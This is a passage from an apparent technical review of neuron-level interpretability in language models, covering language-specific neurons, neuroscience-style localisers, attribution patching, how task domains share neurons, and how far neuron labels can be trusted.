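Unlike entity cells, which respond to one subject, some neurons respond to one language, whatever the text is about. Researchers call them language-specific neurons, a term for neurons that distinguish one language from others, not for those involved in linguistic ability in general. Their effect is unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a model answers in a given language, such as Vietnamese.

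### Language activation probability entropy

The usual way to find these neurons is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). It measures how unevenly a neuron's activity is spread over several languages:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text in each language. The original study used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language.
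2. For each neuron, calculate pₖ, the share of tokens in language k that give it an activation above zero.
3. Divide each pₖ by the sum for all languages. The results, qₖ, add up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ.
5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, then drop those that are not active often enough in any language.

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language, and highest for a neuron that is equally active in all of them. Here are two invented neurons tested on four languages:

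| | Vietnamese | English | French | Chinese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: share of tokens | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| Neuron A: after step 3 | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| Neuron B: share of tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| Neuron B: after step 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Neuron A would count as specific to Vietnamese, although B is active on slightly more Vietnamese text. Step 5 has a second threshold because a neuron active on only 0.57% of Vietnamese tokens and 0.01% of the others would have the same entropy as A. Tang and colleagues set this threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, so in Llama 2 70B a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

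The result depends heavily on these thresholds, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) notes. It also depends on which languages are in the sample. A neuron that responds to both Spanish and Portuguese will look specific to Spanish if nobody tests it on Portuguese.

### Layers, scripts and related languages

In Llama 2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. The second layer had roughly 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had over 1,000 each. The model's internal vectors for translations of the same text were most alike in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues infer that the first layers convert each language into a shared form and the last ones convert it back.

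Newer models mostly lack the early group. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to four of them with 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also finds them mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models, and suggests that instruction tuning moves the early conversion into the shared representation. But instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models tested in *Language Arithmetics*, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, had none.

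Related languages share many neurons. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, most of each language's set. Languages with non-Latin scripts tended to have more neurons of their own and shared few with languages in the Latin script. Many "language" neurons may therefore detect writing systems, which is the view in the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). One example from Tang and colleagues fits this view. With the neurons for Simplified Chinese switched off, Llama 2 answered a Chinese question in Traditional characters mixed with English phrases, so it could still write Chinese but had trouble with the Simplified script.

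### Switching a language off or on

Setting a language's neurons to zero raised Llama 2's perplexity mainly on that language. The effect on the model's answers was less specific. GPT-4 scored the answers of Llama 2 70B from 1 to 10 on questions in each language:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
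| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowered its score much more than zeroing random ones. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score (by 1.62) more than the Spanish score (by 1.50). Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French, Spanish and Vietnamese scores by about one point each. Vietnamese is unrelated to the other two languages, but all three use the Latin alphabet.

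Raising the activations works well when the prompt already calls for the language. Llama 2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons tied to the question's language to their average for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese and from 40% to 99% for Indonesian. The quality of the answers changed little.

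Making a model answer in a language other than the question's is harder. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's average activations to its neurons. With the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, the model answered in the target language 55% of the time, compared with 43% when they didn't switch off the neurons for the question's language. Languages that are common in training data were easier to induce. When the researchers only switched off the English neurons, Llama 3.1 sometimes answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian.

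Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) report a much higher average success rate, over 90%, in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, but they use a more lenient measure. They compare the probability of the correct answer in the target language with that of the same answer in the original language, and count any relative gain as a success, even if the model still prefers the original language by a wide margin.

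In the same study, setting the English neurons to zero while the model read Indonesian unexpectedly shifted it towards English in 84% to 100% of cases. This is probably because these neurons' activations are normally slightly below zero on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises them a little. Setting them to the 10th percentile of their own range did so in only 5% to 34% of cases. Setting a neuron to zero therefore doesn't always turn it off, which matters for every study that uses this method.

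### Transfer between languages

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that changing language neurons did little to improve a model's performance in languages with little training data. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while changing the test language's neurons. On XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, no setting raised accuracy by more than 0.6 points in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu. Fine-tuning only the language neurons did no better than fine-tuning randomly chosen neurons.

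Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity but does not noticeably harm performance on tasks. This holds for XNLI, where zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, but not for their other test, XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Zeroing the LAPE neurons there reduced Llama's share of exactly correct answers from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Mistral Nemo's share fell even more. The difference makes sense if the neurons help the model write in a language, since XQuAD answers are words from the passage while XNLI answers are one of three labels.

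Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the negative result. They report gains of up to 10–20% on some tasks and languages, especially when they activated the neurons of the tested language or a closely related one. They attribute the gains to adding to activations instead of replacing them. They also used models with no prior training on the task, which may have left more room to improve. Rahmanisa and colleagues found smaller gains. Across six models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, compared with −7.2 to +0.5 points for amplifying another language's neurons.

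Their translation results suggest that amplifying these neurons makes the model write in the target language but doesn't improve its translation. They asked SeaLLMs-v3 7B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, to translate English "into the target language" without naming French. Amplifying the French neurons raised the BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt did name French, the score was 30.5 without amplification and 29.1 with it.

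### Choosing neurons by their relevance to the output

LAPE selects neurons by how often they are active, so it tests only the detection claim. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that a neuron should count as language-specific only if the model needs it more for that language than for others. Their method has three stages:

1. Start from the model's output score and pass it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. Each neuron's share is its relevance for that text.
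2. For each language, calculate the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance over many texts. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme. Select neurons with a high kurtosis in one language.
3. Set the selected neurons to zero and test the model in every language.

Kurtosis does not depend on scale, so a neuron with tiny relevance everywhere can still have a high score. Stage 2 therefore only nominates candidates, as Le and Li acknowledge, and the real evidence comes from stage 3. They summarise it in a score called LangSpec-F1. Let Δₜ be the drop in accuracy on the target language, Δₒ the largest drop on any other language, and Sₜ the target's original accuracy. Then

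precision = Δₜ / (Δₜ + Δₒ)

recall = Δₜ / Sₜ

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B on one multiple-choice test per language. An increase in accuracy counts as a drop of zero. The random sets are the same size as the selected ones.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% | |
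| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% | 0.001 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% | 0.034 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% | 0.000 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% | 0.333 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.078 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% | 0.475 |
| Random, for English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 0.127 |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% | 0.153 |
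| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 0.060 |

Setting CRANE's Vietnamese neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and by 10.6 in English, the more affected of the other two languages. Precision is 14.9/25.5, or 0.58, recall is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

LAPE's near-zero scores are a problem for the claim that its neurons are necessary, since even random neurons did more damage. CRANE's scores overstate the evidence for its own neurons. Its Chinese neurons harmed Vietnamese more than Chinese and scored worse than random neurons. A set of neurons can also raise its score just by doing more damage, because a set that harms two languages equally still has a precision of 0.5.

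All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Disabling CRANE's Vietnamese set removed all of the model's advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, but also half of its advantage in English. Disabling the English set removed about half of the advantage in English and three quarters of it in Vietnamese. By this standard, the Vietnamese set was the only one whose loss hurt its own language most, and even that set was far from exclusive to Vietnamese.

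### Neurons that are quiet on English

LAPE finds few neurons for English. In Llama 2 70B, it found 836, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of six other languages. Tang and colleagues speculated that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer dedicated neurons for it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) explains the low count better, by arguing that LAPE looks for the wrong pattern.

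The newer method compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If pₖ(v) is the distribution of activations v in language k, and pₘ(v) the distribution in language m, their overlap is

∫ min(pₖ(v), pₘ(v)) dv

which is 1 when the two are identical and 0 when they have no values in common. The method then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

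In three models, between 63% and 72% of the neurons this method assigned to English alone had a negative average activation on English text. For other languages, the equivalent share was at most 9%. The function that produces these activations never goes below about −0.28, so a neuron with a negative average is nearly inactive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the English neurons' activations averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages. Many of them could as well be called "not English" neurons. LAPE does not identify them because a neuron that is active in six of seven languages has high entropy.

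Setting these neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only 0.01, since most are near zero on English anyway. Giving them their average values from other languages raised the loss by 1.47, which makes a typical English token about a quarter as likely. The speckle neurons in the land-cover test similarly did harm when given the wrong values but not when set to zero. The result is strong evidence that the neurons affect the model, but not that its ability to use English is located in them.

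Replacing the selected neurons' activations raised the loss on the target language by 1.20, averaged over the seven languages. Moving random neurons in the same layers by as many standard deviations raised it by 0.013, so the size of the change does not explain the damage. Changing the quiet neurons also helps switch the model from English to another language. Changing them along with the target language's neurons succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 15% for English neurons that are active on English and 1% for those identified by LAPE.

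Searching for neurons that belong to a single language can also miss neurons that languages share. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, because 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to another language, usually Japanese. Changing 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

The same study found LAPE's neurons more selective than Le and Li did. On the reading test that Le and Li used for Vietnamese, changing a language's LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in that language and 0.1 points in others, averaged over seven languages. Changing the newer method's neurons lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in that language and did not lower it in others. This study used a newer model and replaced the neurons' values with averages from other languages instead of zeros, so LAPE's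 failure in Llama 2 7B may not be general.

Another weakness of LAPE is that, in a gated MLP, it uses only the first factor of the activation, Swish(gᵢ · x), and ignores the second. The full product is positive about half the time in every layer, so counting positive values reveals little about the language. Selecting neurons by the full product reduced LAPE's selectivity by about 80% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 29% for the newer method.

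### Chinese and English in 17 models

Wu and colleagues tested how much the choice of method changes the conclusion. They ranked neurons by attribution (activation multiplied by gradient) on Chinese and English sentences with the same meanings, set the top neurons for one language to zero, and measured the loss on new sentences in both languages.

In all 17 models, zeroing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English, but zeroing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In Llama 3.1 70B, zeroing the English neurons harmed Chinese more. One interpretation is that the models have neurons specific to Chinese but few specific to English.

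But that asymmetry disappeared when the researchers ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages. The result for each language was now significant in seven of the nine models they tested with both rankings. For Chinese, it had been significant in every model under the first ranking, but no longer was in two Qwen models.

The English neurons that are nearly inactive on English text may explain part of this. Attribution multiplies by the activation, so these neurons get almost no score for English, and zeroing them would have almost no effect anyway. Each language was also compared with only one other, so some of the "Chinese" neurons may be shared with Japanese, and some of the "English" ones may respond to any language in the Latin script. Each test used only 12 new sentences per language.

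The sum of the two effects was positive in all 17 models under the first ranking. In every model, then, zeroing the neurons for at least one of the two languages had some selective effect, even where zeroing the English neurons did not.

### What holds under every method

For at least some languages and models, LAPE, CRANE, the distribution-aware method and both of Wu and colleagues' rankings have each found neurons that, when changed, harm performance in one language more than in the others tested. None of them supports the stronger claim that each language has its own separate set. How many neurons a language has, whether English has more than a few, and whether Chinese can be separated from Japanese all depend on the method and the languages compared. The position of these neurons also differs between models, even when LAPE is used to find them in every model.

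The methods also select different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the distribution-aware method 2,972, with 989 in common. Changing the shared neurons raised the loss by 0.27 on the target language and by only 0.001 on others, so selection by both methods is a good sign that a neuron is specific to a language. But changing the 1,983 neurons that only the distribution-aware method selected raised the loss on the target language by 0.30, so no single method's list includes every neuron the model uses for a language.

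## Neurons shared by tasks of the same kind

A neuron can detect Vietnamese from its words and characters. Abilities such as grammar, arithmetic and judging how someone feels are harder to tell apart, because a model may need all of them within one English paragraph. These abilities depend on partly different regions of the human brain, and several groups have looked for a similar division among the units of language models.

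### A localiser borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists define the brain's language network by what it responds to. In a localiser experiment, a person in a scanner reads sentences and then strings of made-up words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". The language network consists of the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted this experiment to language models:

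1. Run the model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Record every unit's activation at the last token.
3. For each unit, divide the difference between its two average activations by the standard error of that difference. This gives a t-value.
4. Keep the units with the highest t-values, at most 1% of the total.

The units here are coordinates of the residual stream at the output of each transformer block, not MLP neurons. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 of them (32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each).

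In ten models, setting language units to zero clearly lowered scores on three tests of grammar and language understanding, even when only 0.125% of a model's units were zeroed, while zeroing random units had little effect. With 1% of its units zeroed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of units were chosen at random. The language units also responded more to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the brain's language network does.

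These results show that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find this separation between language and other abilities in the models. A model without its language units can't understand a question, so it fails any task posed in words.

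### Localising reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network is active during difficult mental work, so they compared hard sums with easy ones. The localiser for the theory of mind network, which is active when people think about what others believe, compared ten stories about someone's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

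Zeroing the selected units impaired reasoning as expected in only three of ten models, and theory of mind in only four of ten.

A larger follow-up by Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, had less favourable results. It tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, comparing the selected 1% of units with random units and with the units least active during the task. Zeroing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also harmed performance on all three theory of mind benchmarks more than zeroing the theory of mind units did.

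The small number of stories may be part of the problem. With so few examples, many units will score highly by luck, as with the personality questionnaire, and a rule that always keeps the top 1% will select them. More stories would fix this, but the localiser would still test only the detection claim.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests whether a neuron's activation affects the model's answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt and on a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. They then copy one neuron's activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. Testing a million neurons this way takes a million runs for each pair of prompts.

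Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once using gradients:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is neuron i's activation on the original prompt and zᵢ′ is its activation on the altered one. L measures how much higher the model scores the original answer than the altered one, and ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation.

Suppose the prompts are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", and L is the preference for "are" over "is". Neuron A has an activation of 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular, with a gradient of 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so replacing its plural activation with its singular one should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.4. Neuron B has activations of 6 and 1 but a gradient of 0.01, so its score is 0.05. A therefore has more effect on the verb, even though B is better at detecting the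 plural.

The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the neuron's activation, so it can be wrong when the gradient changes between the two activations. It also gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, even if the model's output depends heavily on that neuron. The method therefore finds neurons that affect which of two answers the model gives, but misses those that play the same role in producing both.

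### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used attribution patching to compare the neurons behind 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In one social task, the model should answer that Ali feels joyful if he "just won the competition" and sad if he "just lost" it.

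For each task, the researchers measured every neuron's score at the last token before the answer and added up its scores over all the pairs of prompts. They kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks in the same way as for expert units.

Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Each task had 1,311 neurons, so two tasks shared about 300 neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only one or two, so the domains are not fully separate. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

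To test the causal claim, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced their activations with those from the altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
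|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average to 19.1. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar to each other, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. For social reasoning, the difference between the losses inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

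The size of the loss also depends on the type of intervention. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from the altered prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only 6.2. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9 and 3.7 points. Even zeroing did more damage within the domain than outside it, so the neurons' effects are selective. But the small losses suggest that a model can do most of a related task without them.

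The separation is also clearest among the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons for each task instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

The language neurons had almost no effect on reasoning, whereas the localiser's language units were needed for every task, probably because the two studies selected different kinds of units. The localiser favours any unit that responds to normal sentences. Attribution patching compares almost identical prompts, so it favours neurons that affect the choice between "is" and "are" over those needed to read English at all. *The LLM Language Network* therefore describes something much broader than the grammar neurons Han and colleagues found. Within grammar, their result agrees with *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), whose title is its main finding.

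### Could the prompts explain the groups?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words and formats. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues used two controls to check whether this similarity was enough to produce the groups.

One check repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the tasks. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in at most 9% of the pairs in any reasoning domain, where chance is 25%. It scored below chance because it often chose the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6. GPT-2 received the same prompts as the large models, so the prompts alone don't produce the full pattern.

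But GPT-2 small is smaller than the other models as well as less able. It has only 36,864 neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. A better comparison would be one of the large models early in its training, before it could do the tasks.

The other control grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures of words and meaning. The groups from the best measure, which compares whole sentences, matched the four domains with an agreement of 0.39, half the figure for neuron overlap. Two tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This extra sharing was much smaller after accounting for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than after accounting for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning therefore seems to explain only part of the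 overlap.

Neither control accounts for similarities between the tasks' answers. The researchers measured attribution just before the answer, where neurons that promote particular words are likely to score highly. Many arithmetic and code tasks have numbers as answers, so they could share neurons that promote digits without sharing any reasoning. Comparing tasks that need the same reasoning but different kinds of answer would help show whether the shared neurons are involved in the reasoning or only in producing the answer.

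### Neurons that recur from one example to the next

Adding up scores over a thousand examples doesn't show whether the model uses the same neurons each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined each example separately. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people receives something, picking an object's colour from a list, and easy and hard science questions.

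For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit, meaning the parts of the model responsible for the answer. The task's circuit S contains the neurons that appear in at least half of these. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, and n is the number of examples, then

reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The median was 3.9% with one attribution method and 4.5% with another. When a neuron had to appear in 85% of the examples, reuse was practically zero.

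The few neurons that did recur were specific to their task, though not completely. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, or by 26.8 points more with the second attribution method. But in Gemma 2 2B, zeroing another task's neurons still lowered accuracy on addition, colours and the science questions by 26% to 31% of its original value. On the task about two people, zeroing the task's own circuit left accuracy unchanged.

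Li and Subramani found the opposite pattern when they treated whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts of a circuit. Between 78% and 89% of an example's circuit recurred, but zeroing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as zeroing its own. This makes sense because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block but different neurons.

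The two attribution methods also selected largely different neurons, with an average overlap of only 0.16 between their circuits for the same task. Both methods multiply the difference in activation by a gradient, but one uses integrated gradients and the other changes the rules for calculating the gradient. Zeroing either set of neurons still harmed the task they were selected for more than the other tasks. Together, these results support the claim that each set has a causal role in its task, but count against the claim that the task is localised in either set.

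### How both results can be true

Han and colleagues found that related tasks share neurons, while Li and Subramani found that even two examples of the same task mostly don't. Both findings can be true because the two studies combine examples in different ways.

Suppose neuron C contributes 1 point to the right answer on each of 1,000 addition problems. Neuron D contributes 5 points, but only on 50 of the problems, perhaps those with a particular digit in the answer. If researchers rank neurons by total score, C comes out ahead with 1,000 points to D's 250, even though D contributes five times as much as C on each of those 50 problems.

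If each problem involves a few neurons like C and many like D, the top 0.1% of neurons for the whole task will mostly be like C. Other arithmetic tasks may share those neurons, which would produce the overlap that Han and colleagues found. Most of the circuit for any single problem will still consist of neurons like D, which don't recur, and this would produce the low reuse that Li and Subramani found.

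Even when reuse is only 4%, the recurring neurons can have a large effect on accuracy, because reuse is a count of neurons, regardless of the size of their effects. Zeroing the recurring neurons removed about half of the models' original accuracy, beyond the loss from zeroing random neurons.

Another difference is where the studies measured attribution. Han and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, while Li and Subramani added up scores over all tokens. Li and Subramani's method would therefore count neurons that respond to a particular name or number earlier in the prompt, and these change from one example to the next. Circuit size is a less likely explanation, since reuse was low at every size Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30% of neurons.

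If Han and colleagues are right, addition and Boolean logic should share neurons, because both are formal reasoning. But in Li and Subramani's models they shared almost none, and only the easy and hard science questions overlapped much. These models were much smaller, and most were poor at Boolean logic, with accuracies of 57% to 88% where guessing gives 50%. Sharing across different kinds of formal reasoning may develop only in models that are good at all of them. Applying the reuse measure to the larger models and their 46 tasks would test this.

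### Whether training data draws the boundaries

*Decodable But Not Detachable* proposes that a domain gets separable neurons only if its training text uses different tokens from other text. The study compared two sets of domains in three existing models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first set was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The second was four groups of academic subjects, tested with questions in English: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

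The researchers measured each neuron's average absolute activation in each domain, M, and calculated the share belonging to domain d:

share = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has a share of 0.25 in each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject group, while 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons did for languages and code. A probe could still identify the subject of a question with over 85% accuracy, so the models represent the subject without neurons devoted to it.

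Next, the researchers zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain. For languages and code, this raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 more than zeroing random neurons did. An increase of 1.82 makes a typical token about a sixth as likely. The loss on the other domains hardly changed.

Academic subjects show a weak version of the same effect. Zeroing a subject's neurons harmed that subject about 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as it harmed the others, on average. The study's description of the pattern of damage as flat is therefore too strong.

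The researchers inferred their explanation from existing models and didn't train any on different data. It is plausible that training on Chinese mostly adjusts neurons that are rarely active on English, while training on biology and training on physics adjust many of the same neurons. But their method favours this result. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters will have a high share for Chinese, whereas two English exam questions have so many words in common that few neurons could be active on only one of them.

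Han and colleagues, as well as Li and Subramani, found task-specific neurons using English prompts because they selected neurons by their effect on the answer. This is evidence against the claim that separable neurons form only where the tokens differ. *Decodable But Not Detachable* acknowledges that gradient-based methods might find other neurons. A direct test would be to train two models on the same subjects, giving each subject its own vocabulary in only one of the models.

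The study's results on mathematics fit better with those of Han and colleagues. On 150 maths problems written in English, zeroing the neurons for code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the neurons for English had a smaller effect in all three models. Mathematics and code therefore seem to share neurons, as they do in the larger models.

### The comparison with the brain

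Han and colleagues argue that brains and language models independently developed the same organisation. Using only a few neurons for each task saves the brain energy, but nothing in a language model's training rewards it for having fewer active neurons. The researchers suggest that both systems separate different kinds of reasoning because this keeps them from interfering with one another.

The comparison with evolution is weakened by the fact that language models learn from text that people wrote. People already tend to put sums, programs and stories about feelings in different texts. If a model's neurons follow the divisions in its training data, as *Decodable But Not Detachable* proposes, the model could develop human-like groups of neurons without the pressures that shaped the brain.

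The match with brain networks is also partly assumed. Han and colleagues note that many of their tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to networks according to what each network is thought to do. Brain networks also occupy particular regions, whereas the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning are mixed together in the same middle and late layers.

A model can develop specialised regions if its training encourages them. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that was trained with an objective that organises units in space and developed regions selective for language, demanding mathematics and false beliefs. The selectivity for false beliefs was very weak, with a d′ of 0.15. If activations are normally distributed, that is an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above chance. Han and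 colleagues point out that the study did not test whether these units affect the model's answers.

Direct comparisons with brain recordings support a more modest parallel. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that models' internal representations can predict how this brain network responds to new sentences, but does not claim a one-to-one correspondence. Such predictions show that models and brains represent some of the same information about a sentence, but not that they divide their work in the same way.

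Training a model on text in which every passage mixes arithmetic, physical events and people's feelings could test the interference explanation against the training-data explanation. If interference causes the separation, the model should still develop different neurons for each kind of reasoning. If the divisions in the training data cause it, the neurons should overlap much more than in current models.

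## How far a neuron's description can be trusted

Studies of languages, facts and reasoning start with a concept and search for its neurons. Researchers who want to understand a whole model often start with a neuron instead and ask what it responds to. Usually a person, or another language model, examines the inputs that activate the neuron most and names what they share.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample of those it responds to. If a neuron is active on 1% of a billion tokens, it is active 10 million times, so a label based on its top 20 examples reflects 0.0002% of those cases.

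Top examples also can't show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on other animals. The label "animal" fits its top pictures as well as "pet" does, because the pets in them are all animals. Only pictures of animals that leave the neuron inactive, such as bears and flamingos, can rule out the broader label.

### One unit with three apparent meanings

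A label can also depend on which texts the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) recorded the final vector that BERT computes for each of about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given coordinate, they read the ten sentences from one source with the highest values.

On Quora, coordinate 221 was highest for questions about what songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia sets, it was highest for sentences that begin with a date, such as one about the Battle of Britain. In the novels, it was highest for text about people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these sets could have labelled the coordinate with confidence.

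Two people judged each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four sources, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

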